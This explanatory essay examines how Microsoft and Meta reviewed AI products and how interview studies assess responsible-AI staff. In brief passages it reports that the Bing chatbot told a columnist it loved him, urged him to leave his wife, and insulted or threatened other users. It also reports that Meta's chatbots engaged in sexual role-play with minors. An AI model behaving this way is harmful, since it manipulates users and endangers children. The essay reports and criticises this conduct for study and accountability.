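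The review process's share of the credit is less certain. In 2023 Microsoft linked the Californian refusal to its sensitive use programme, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But the refusal came no later than the programme's first months, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in crediting its procedures with a decision that later looked wise.

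Microsoft's broader ban on police sales had more to do with events outside the company. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. IBM had left the market earlier that week, and the day before Smith's statement Amazon had suspended police use for a year (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The 2019 refusal shows that Microsoft already had doubts about such sales, but it made them public policy only after its competitors had acted.

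### The Bing chatbot

The programme's first big test in a consumer product went badly. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI gave Microsoft a powerful new language model. Crampton said that Microsoft "straightaway" assembled a group of testers to probe its capabilities and limits, as Chambers reported in the magazine Technology Record. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology.

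Within days, users were publishing bizarre conversations. In an exchange of about two hours with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users received insults and threats, and one argued with it about what year it was.

On 15 February Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. It also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Two days later it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, but it began to relax the limits within a week.

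The five-question limit was crude, but it constrained the running system immediately, and Microsoft could easily have launched with it. After months of testing, evidently nobody with the power to require the limit was convinced it was needed. Perhaps the testers concentrated on short exchanges in which someone asks a search engine for something dangerous, or perhaps they did find the problem and managers thought it tolerable. Microsoft's remark about entertainment fits the first explanation better.

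### The closure of Ethics and Society

A month after the launch, during a round of 10,000 job cuts across the company, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. Platformer, which broke the news in March 2023, reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven.

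Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It also thanked the team for its "trailblazing work". Microsoft's account may well be accurate, and the office that ran the sensitive use reviews stayed open.

But Platformer also obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October reorganisation, in which an executive told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, were pressing staff hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Scott now leads the Responsible AI Council with Smith. No public evidence shows that Microsoft closed the team because of anything the team said about Bing, and the cuts had begun before the chatbot launched. Still, Microsoft lost people whose job was to anticipate product failures while it was rushing out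 a chatbot that failed in a way the company had not foreseen.

### Israel's use of Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud, which rents storage, computing power and AI services to other organisations. In 2025, after months of press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft investigated whether the Israeli military was using Azure to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reported on 15 May that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. They found no evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed anyone, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

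On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets published a very different account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it aimed to store "a million calls an hour". The article drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

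The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its collection to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft said it had never known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls, and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not storing or processing any data for it, but Microsoft's next review made that denial hard to believe.

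The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the Guardian's claims. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting some of these claims, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions but continued to sell it other services and to support Israel's cybersecurity.

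The unit may already have moved the recordings by then. GeekWire cites the Guardian's report that the unit moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement, but the surveillance may have continued, and a supplier often can't do more than that when the customer can switch to another provider.

### What a cloud supplier can see

Microsoft says it missed all this because it does not read its customers' files. Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is more a promise than a technical barrier, but it is a good one, because hospitals, newspapers and Microsoft's own competitors rent space on clouds like Azure. If Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever somebody made an accusation, governments would soon accuse dissidents to get their files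 opened.

A supplier can learn a lot without reading the customer's files. It knows who the customer is, what the customer buys, how much data the customer stores and in which country. It also has its employees' emails with the customer, and sometimes engineers who helped build the system. It can't normally see what happens on a customer's own servers or on another company's cloud, a limit Microsoft acknowledged in May.

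A supplier can tell which customers to question by who they are, without listening to their calls. For example, a bank and the electronic surveillance unit of a military occupying a neighbouring territory might both store enormous numbers of recorded phone calls and pay for automatic translation. Their bills might look alike, but the supplier would know to question the surveillance unit. Human Rights Watch argued in *Palestine* (2025) that Microsoft had ample reason for heightened checks, given years of reports by the United Nations, journalists and human rights groups.

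The second review is the best evidence for this view. It relied entirely on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and these were enough to justify switching off the services. The Guardian's sources told the investigators what to look for, but Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, when it found nothing wrong. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules, which a supplier can do without reading any of the customer's data.

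Microsoft may also have struggled to see what its Israeli subsidiary was doing. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises Israeli press reports that the investigation examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. The public summary of Microsoft's inquiry doesn't mention departures.

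Once Microsoft had the evidence, it was in a strong position to act. The data was in its own data centres, and its standard terms banned mass surveillance. Google may have neither advantage in its Pentagon contract. Microsoft was also not part of Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud programme with Google and Amazon, which reportedly limits the suppliers' right to cut off service.

### Routine review and outside exposure

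Routine review led Microsoft to restrict synthetic voices, end emotion recognition, add safeguards to Cowork and, if its later account is right, turn down the Californian police. The Bing limits and the Azure shut-off followed public exposure. The 2020 ban on police sales falls between these two groups.

The reviews worked when Microsoft was considering a particular product or deal and could still easily say no, but they worked less well on behaviour by the chatbot or the customer that appeared only after launch. Microsoft does not mention a sensitive use review in its account of the Azure case. This may be because storage is not AI, although a vast archive of civilians' calls, searched with AI tools, fits the human rights test almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because any scandals they prevent don't make the news.

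In June 2026 Microsoft closed the inquiry and announced changes to make more of this work part of its routine checks. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it is strengthening the reviews it does before signing national security deals. It will also review sensitive projects again when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. Employees can now report misuse anonymously through a portal called Trusted Technology Review.

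The second change deals most directly with what went wrong. The partnership with Unit 8200 dates from 2021, and even a careful review that year could not have considered how the unit would use its archive in a war that started in 2023. But none of the changes gives an outsider the right to check Microsoft's conclusions. Shareholders have already rejected a proposal on the company's human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). In July, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, published a new proposal, which notes that the misuse was found by the Guardian rather than by Microsoft's own checks.

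The reporting portal could reduce Microsoft's dependence on journalists if the employees who know most are free to use it. Some of them may hold security clearances from a foreign government, which can make it illegal for them to tell Microsoft what a customer is doing. Microsoft says it will review how it manages these clearances, but it has also promised to obey each country's secrecy laws.

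## How Meta approved and withdrew rules for its chatbots

Staff from several departments at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approved a document for the people training its chatbots. It said that romantic conversations with children were acceptable. Meta deleted the passages allowing this in August 2025, after a news agency asked about them.

Meta also has a product review that a US regulator ordered and can enforce, unlike the voluntary programmes at Google and Microsoft. The review covers only privacy, so even if it worked perfectly, it might not prevent a chatbot from flirting with a child.

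### Two teams in 14 months

Meta broke up two ethics teams shortly before it released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character and keep the user company. The earlier team, Responsible Innovation, started in 2018 and helped product teams spot problems early. Meta dissolved it in September 2022, when it had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, according to Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team* (2022). Meta expected to find other roles for most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job.

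In November 2023, eight months after Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which worked on the safety of its AI products. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reported that most members moved to the Generative AI division, formed that February, and the others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the team members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands responsible AI team*. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta wanted them "closer to the development of core products and technologies".

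Google gave much the same reason for its 2024 reorganisation, and the drawback was also the same, because most of Meta's specialists now worked for the division building the chatbots.

### The review Meta cannot abolish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data under an order since 2012. In 2019 the government accused the company of breaking that order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The company paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a much stricter order.

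The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must record the safeguards and whether it approved the project, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Projects that pose a material privacy risk, including anything directed to minors, need a longer written statement that also lists the safeguards Meta knew about but did not adopt and explains why.

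Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers send these statements to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to an outside assessor. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years, for 20 years, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. Meta chooses the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice, and Meta can't dismiss the assessor without the committee's consent. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

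Google ended DeepMind's health panel by reorganising the division the panel reviewed. Meta could not remove the FTC's assessor that way, but the FTC's order lets Meta decide who or what does the reviewing, and in 2025 the company began automating most of it.

### From reviewers to a questionnaire

Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of Meta's reviews of privacy and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach Meta's billions of users. NPR, the US public radio network, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*).

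Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists risks and requirements for addressing them, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met those requirements. The team also decides whether a person should review the project, either because it involves new risks or because the team wants more feedback.

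Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. But the internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained show it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity.

There is a good case for automating some of this work. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said that automated systems could cut duplicated effort, though she wanted people to check them. Software can also apply the same checks to every routine change, such as one to a settings menu, and record each one. Those records help a company that must give an assessor a list of every privacy decision. The order does not require a person to do the review.

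As with Microsoft's questionnaire, much depends on whether the product team recognises a risky project. For example, a team that lets an existing chatbot remember what a user told it last month might describe the change as a small improvement to memory. A child-safety specialist would see that the chatbot could now build a relationship with a lonely 13-year-old, but if the questionnaire never reaches the specialist, perhaps nobody will ask about that risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen some earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises".

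In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". That may be true of compliance, which means meeting existing written requirements. Under the FTC order, Meta can remove the holder of Protti's post only if most of the independent privacy committee agrees, but the order gives no such protection to the reviewers who worked below him.

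### What the chatbot standards allowed

People approved Meta's chatbot rules, which makes them an awkward example for critics of automation. Reuters disclosed the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on 14 August 2025, in a report that Global News republished in full as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the products. It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

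A document like this can directly affect how a chatbot behaves. People who train a chatbot typically grade its draft replies, and the model learns to produce more of what they grade well. If the chatbot drafts a flirtatious reply to a child and the rules list such replies as acceptable, the grader has no reason to mark it down. The standards said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but the chatbot could still give replies that were only just acceptable.

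The standards allowed chatbots to have "conversations that are romantic or sensual" with children. In one example of an acceptable response, a chatbot told a shirtless eight-year-old that it treasured every inch of the child's body. The standards did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Someone had therefore considered what to allow, which makes the permissive passages harder to dismiss as a drafting mistake.

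Other sections allowed the chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about living people if it said the stories were untrue. The rules on sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift were stricter. The suggested response to one request for such a picture was an image of her holding an enormous fish.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta already prohibited content that sexualises children, though he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the revised document.

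### What the approval meant

Global News reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, "including its chief ethicist", approved the standards, "according to the document". The evidence is therefore the document's own list of approvals, which is good evidence that these departments signed off on the standards as a whole. It does not establish whether the ethicist, whom Global News does not name, wrote, read or agreed with the passages on children, or could have stopped the document by refusing to approve it.

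The ethicist's job seems to be mainly advisory. Health Evolution's *Discussion Leader*, a speaker's biography, describes ethics work at Meta as identifying ethical considerations in the company's AI and designing tools for "ethics-forward product work", neither of which amounts to a veto. The ethicist may have approved the document because most of its 200 pages made the chatbots safer, or after losing an argument about one page. The ethicist may also have read the passages and thought them acceptable.

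On 8 September 2025, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to Meta to ask how it had produced, approved and used the standards, and how it added and approved examples (Markey, 2025). The question about examples was a good one, because a reviewer can approve a sensible general rule without noticing what someone later writes beneath it. Meta does not appear to have published an answer.

Each department could have done its job properly and still let the rule through. A lawyer might have asked whether a romantic but non-explicit conversation broke the law. An engineer might have asked whether contractors in different countries could apply the limit consistently, and the under-13 rule is at least fairly clear. Policy staff might have compared the text with Meta's existing rules on sexual content. Perhaps nobody had the job of asking whether a chatbot should talk romantically with a child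 at all. This is a guess about what happened inside Meta, but committees often divide decisions this way, and a list of signatures then makes the result look better examined than it was.

Meta's explanation that the passages were an error is a weak defence of its review process. If the passages contradicted company policy, several departments approved the rulebook without catching the contradiction. If they reflected what managers wanted at the time, the process produced an accurate record of a bad decision.

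### The objections of safety staff

Internal emails and messages show that some of Meta's safety staff had objected well before Reuters saw the standards. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the documents in an ongoing lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. They became public in January 2026, and Reuters described them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

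In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. They seem to have at least partly persuaded Zuckerberg. According to a message from February, he thought adults should not have romances with underage characters and the AI companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

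He was less receptive to broader limits. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One of them said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of generative AI had refused, citing his decision. These leaders apparently ran the division that had taken in most of the Responsible AI team four months earlier. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the company's approach to sexualised companions unwise.

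This evidence is limited because the state chose which documents to cite, and none is a message from Zuckerberg himself. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". But Stone said in the company's defence that the documents showed Zuckerberg "giving the direction" to keep explicit chatbots from younger users. Both sides therefore describe Zuckerberg as setting the limits personally. The safety staff could advise him, and he took some of their advice.

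The limits he did favour evidently did not work. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages. This happened even though the objectors, who had warned about it, had apparently won the argument inside the company.

### Teenagers' access and the lawsuits

After the disclosure, Meta changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to the AI companions until it had built a new version. That was close to what Markey had requested in 2023.

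The second change is easier to trust because blocking teenagers' access doesn't rely on a model following its rules. But Meta has to know who is a teenager, and a 12-year-old who claims to be 30 may still get through. Meta's policies already banned sexual role-play with minors when the Journal ran its tests, so the new rules are weak evidence of how the chatbots now behave. Repeated tests by outsiders, using accounts that look like teenagers' and some registered with a false age, would be much better evidence.

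Courts have since imposed far larger costs on Meta, though mostly over its social networks. In the New Mexico case, a jury set a penalty of $375 million. *Meta faces landmark US trial over alleged harm to children* (Hamit, 2026) reported that a court added $567 million and five years of supervised reforms in August 2026, and that Meta said it would appeal. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the case is about addiction, a mental health crisis and sexual exploitation on Meta's products. The chatbot documents came out through this lawsuit, but the outcome can hardly be called a ruling on chatbots.

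The same month, Meta settled with 29 other states. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, puts the cost at about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if conditions such as similar commitments by other platforms are met. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) gives a total of more than $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It must limit teenagers' time on its networks, develop ways to detect children under 13 and accept an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of the states will choose. The measures in Hunton's summary do not mention chatbots, though better age detection could help keep children away from them.

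### Would an enforceable review have stopped the rule?

If Meta had put a romantic chatbot for 15-year-olds through the privacy review that the FTC requires, the chatbot would have needed the longer written statement because it was a product directed to minors. The reviewers would have had to say what the chatbot collected, how long Meta kept what the teenager told it, who could see that information and which privacy safeguards the company had decided against. These are useful questions, especially since Meta told Markey in 2023 that it was "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults.

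None of these questions concerns what the chatbot says. The FTC order requires Meta to protect the "integrity" of personal information, which means keeping it from being corrupted or falsified. Meta's integrity reviews are separate and deal with harmful content. A chatbot that writes romantic messages could pass if Meta stored the messages securely and told users how it would use them.

Meta's process for approving the chatbot standards came closer to addressing harm to children than the FTC's procedure did, but it had much less force. As far as anyone outside Meta knows, no outsider was entitled to see the standards, and nobody had to record which safeguards managers had refused. If the FTC's procedure had covered harm to children, the decision against parental controls and the reasons for it would probably have been written down and sent to an assessor within months. Zuckerberg could still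 have refused the controls, but he would have known that an outsider would read his reasons. Instead, the public learned of the decision two years later because a state sued.

Even on privacy, the assessor reports problems but cannot stop a launch. The FTC tried to change this in May 2023, after the assessor found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme (quoted in IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data*). FTC (2023) proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products without the assessor's written confirmation about the state of the programme. It also proposed barring Meta from making money from minors' data.

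An outsider with that authority would have more power than any reviewer at Google or Microsoft. But under the proposal, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the assessor would have had to confirm that the programme had no weaknesses. A gap in WhatsApp's paperwork might therefore have held up a safer chatbot on Instagram. A power to hold back only the product with the problem would be easier to defend.

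Meta went to court to block the FTC's proposed changes. A judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, an appeals court reversed him, and by April 2026 the government was resisting Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings, according to *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026). On 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement, according to *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). In the three and a half years since the FTC made its proposal, Meta has released its AI companions, withdrawn them from teenagers and automated much of its risk review.

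## What studies of responsible AI staff have found

Responsible AI staff have described their work to researchers, usually anonymously. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or oversee AI in companies. It found that responsible AI work has become more professional since 2019, but in more than 120 of the studies, researchers reported that companies often give it low priority.

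The review covers peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each. Surveys were used in 28 studies, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two.

The figure of more than 120 is a count of papers, not companies, and many researchers probably interviewed people at the same few firms. It shows that the complaint is common and has lasted for years, but not what share of companies neglect the work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft benefits from good news about corporate programmes, so the favourable findings deserve a little more suspicion than the critical ones.

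### What has improved

In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Some discovered biases "by happenstance" or discussed them in "water cooler conversations". After 2023, researchers found companies with regular procedures for fairness testing, which compares a system's results for different groups of people. Some teams now considered bias while still defining the problem the system would solve.

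Companies created specialist jobs, wrote internal policies and made some checklists and audits compulsory. Many practitioners had adopted software for measuring bias, which few had used before 2022. Some teams invited users to look for faults or kept databases of failures that users reported. A few companies counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

The best evidence of growing awareness comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people, so later studies may have found more fairness testing partly because there were more fairness testers to interview, though the existence of those jobs is itself a change.

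Practitioners' skills have improved less than their awareness. Some ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and then used the flattering results to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex, which often fails because other details can reveal a person's sex. The studies also provide little evidence about the companies that build the strongest models. Few focused on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

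### Why advice often changes nothing

Three interview studies help explain the low priority. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 "ethics owners", people responsible for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, nearly all of whom worked on responsible AI. One of Ali's co-authors works at Google Research.

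Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs they were supposed to question: that talented engineers can be trusted to judge the effects of their own products, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics therefore tended to become a checklist or a piece of software, which engineers could finish and then forget about. One interviewee said ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it.

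Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Eleven of their 26 interviewees volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees mostly described product teams as agreeable rather than hostile, but the teams had to meet launch dates that executives set partly to impress investors. Product managers also controlled the money and staff time that a fix would need. An ethics specialist who wanted better training data might have to ask a product manager to pay for it out of the project's own budget, which gave the manager a reason to refuse.

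Changes are harder to make when responsible AI staff join a project late. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when release was near. If a reviewer of the hospital debt agent asks during planning for a person to approve each referral, the engineers can design the agent that way. If the reviewer asks a week before launch, the company has to rebuild part of the product and find people to approve the referrals. Interviewees had much better experiences when they joined a project early.

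Companies also find it far easier to measure a product's success, through revenue and clicks, than a reviewer's, because the reviewer's best result is that nothing goes wrong. One intern's team had to show that failing to slow a platform down would cost the company more than slowing it, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. When specialists offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

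Some specialists got around this by presenting ethics as a matter of product quality. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This works when the more ethical product also sells better, but it is less useful if the debt agent collects more money by frightening patients.

Reviewers also depend on product teams' engineers to explain the model, and an engineer who finds them annoying can stop answering. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," one interviewee said. Reviewers therefore spent more time with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, which may have needed them most. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, then broke up the relationships reviewers had built.

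Some product staff barely knew the specialists existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny, but a director the researchers interviewed also said he had never needed his company's fairness team, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

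Finally, raising a problem is often risky for the employee who does it. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he feared having to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Deng and colleagues found that design and policy posts in responsible AI were scarce and often insecure. Employees who could lose their jobs for objecting have good reason to object only in the worst cases.

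Compulsory procedures can take some of this burden off individuals. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under a system like Microsoft's sensitive use review. They generally liked it because it caught things product teams might have missed.

Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held proposed giving people at many levels, from ordinary employees to investors, a veto on AI systems that nobody could overrule. This would give objectors power, but if hundreds of people held a veto, one mistaken objection could end a useful project. A right to delay a launch until a senior manager answers the objection in writing would be weaker but more practical.

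### How regulation strengthens staff

Laws give responsible AI staff some of the authority that their employers have not given them. A manager can dismiss a colleague's concern about fairness as opinion, but if the company could be fined, its lawyers get involved, and managers are used to obeying them. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cited European privacy law, or rules on finance and healthcare, to get money and time for their work. Laws that had not yet taken effect also helped, because companies began hiring people and writing policies in advance.

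Laws can also give engineers the pass-or-fail standard they ask for. In all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, privacy came first, which Deng and colleagues link to existing privacy law. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. Some also feared badly designed rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect data on its users' race or sex.

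Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. They turned parts of the European Union's AI Act into 14 requirements and asked the developers how to meet them. The developers supported requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, but saw those meant to prove compliance as box-ticking. The study covered one small company, whose products did not yet fall under the Act's high-risk rules.

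A more serious danger is that companies will adopt procedures to satisfy a court and carry on as before. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and cite research by Edelman on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Studies of AI in finance, recruitment and healthcare also found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned qualified people to do it. Staff would gain more from a law that made managers explain what they did about each risk than from one that only required a report.

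### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, one of which included "empowering trust and safety teams". Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

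The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta scored 67% and Apple 13%.

Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This result only weakly supports what staff told interviewers, because a company may give its reviewers power without publishing the details. The companies had never promised to publish anything about most of the commitments. Google's point rests on its own description of its process.

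Other scores also need careful reading. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. For protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second.

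Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. In the same year, its own safety staff were losing the argument over parental controls for its chatbots, but no public document mentioned this. A company also gets the same point for something it was already doing, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything.

### The ethics-washing argument

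Critics have a harsher explanation for why reviewers have so little power. They accuse companies of ethics washing, or using ethics activity to improve their image or fend off regulation without changing what they do. A chapter in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that companies often start internal ethics work to avoid financial loss or a damaged reputation. The work then becomes cautious because it depends on the company's money and senior managers' approval. The chapter concludes that the industry will benefit more than the public as long as the company makes the final decision and its ethics programme is mostly rhetoric.

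Some insiders at least partly agree. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". At Silicon Valley events, the researchers routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away. Wilfley and colleagues found that only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. This is weaker evidence, because an article can deal with an ethical problem without using the word.

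The main reply to the charge of ethics-washing is that a team set up for bad motives can still be useful. An executive may hire reviewers for the publicity, and the reviewers may then find that the debt agent threatens patients with prison. They would hardly need a veto, because most engineers would gladly fix it. Ali and colleagues reject the simplest version of the charge because their interviewees did get products changed, though inconsistently. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so any harms that reviewers prevented would mostly stay hidden.

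This reply is a good reason not to call internal review useless, but it doesn't show that review works, because outsiders would also hear nothing if reviewers had prevented no harm. Both sides could be right, since a programme might prevent some harms at one company while helping to persuade legislators that no law is needed, which would leave people unprotected everywhere else.

### What interviews cannot settle

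Interviews are good for learning how an argument unfolds inside a company, but they are a poor way to count prevented harms. The people who agree to talk may not be representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Former employees may be angrier than those who stayed, and current employees may be more careful, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

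A larger problem is that honest reviewers often don't know what difference their work made. Someone who removed a threat from the debt agent's letters can't say whether an engineer would have noticed it the next day, or whether it would have driven a patient to skip treatment. Complaints are ambiguous too, because reviewers would ask for more time and authority whether their programme was effective but overworked or simply useless. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said that clients had failed to carry out recommendations, but the figure doesn't measure how many recommendations the clients did carry out.

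Watching people work avoids some of these problems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one organisation with a well-developed system of responsible AI templates and training. Data scientists largely ignored the system, and one team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

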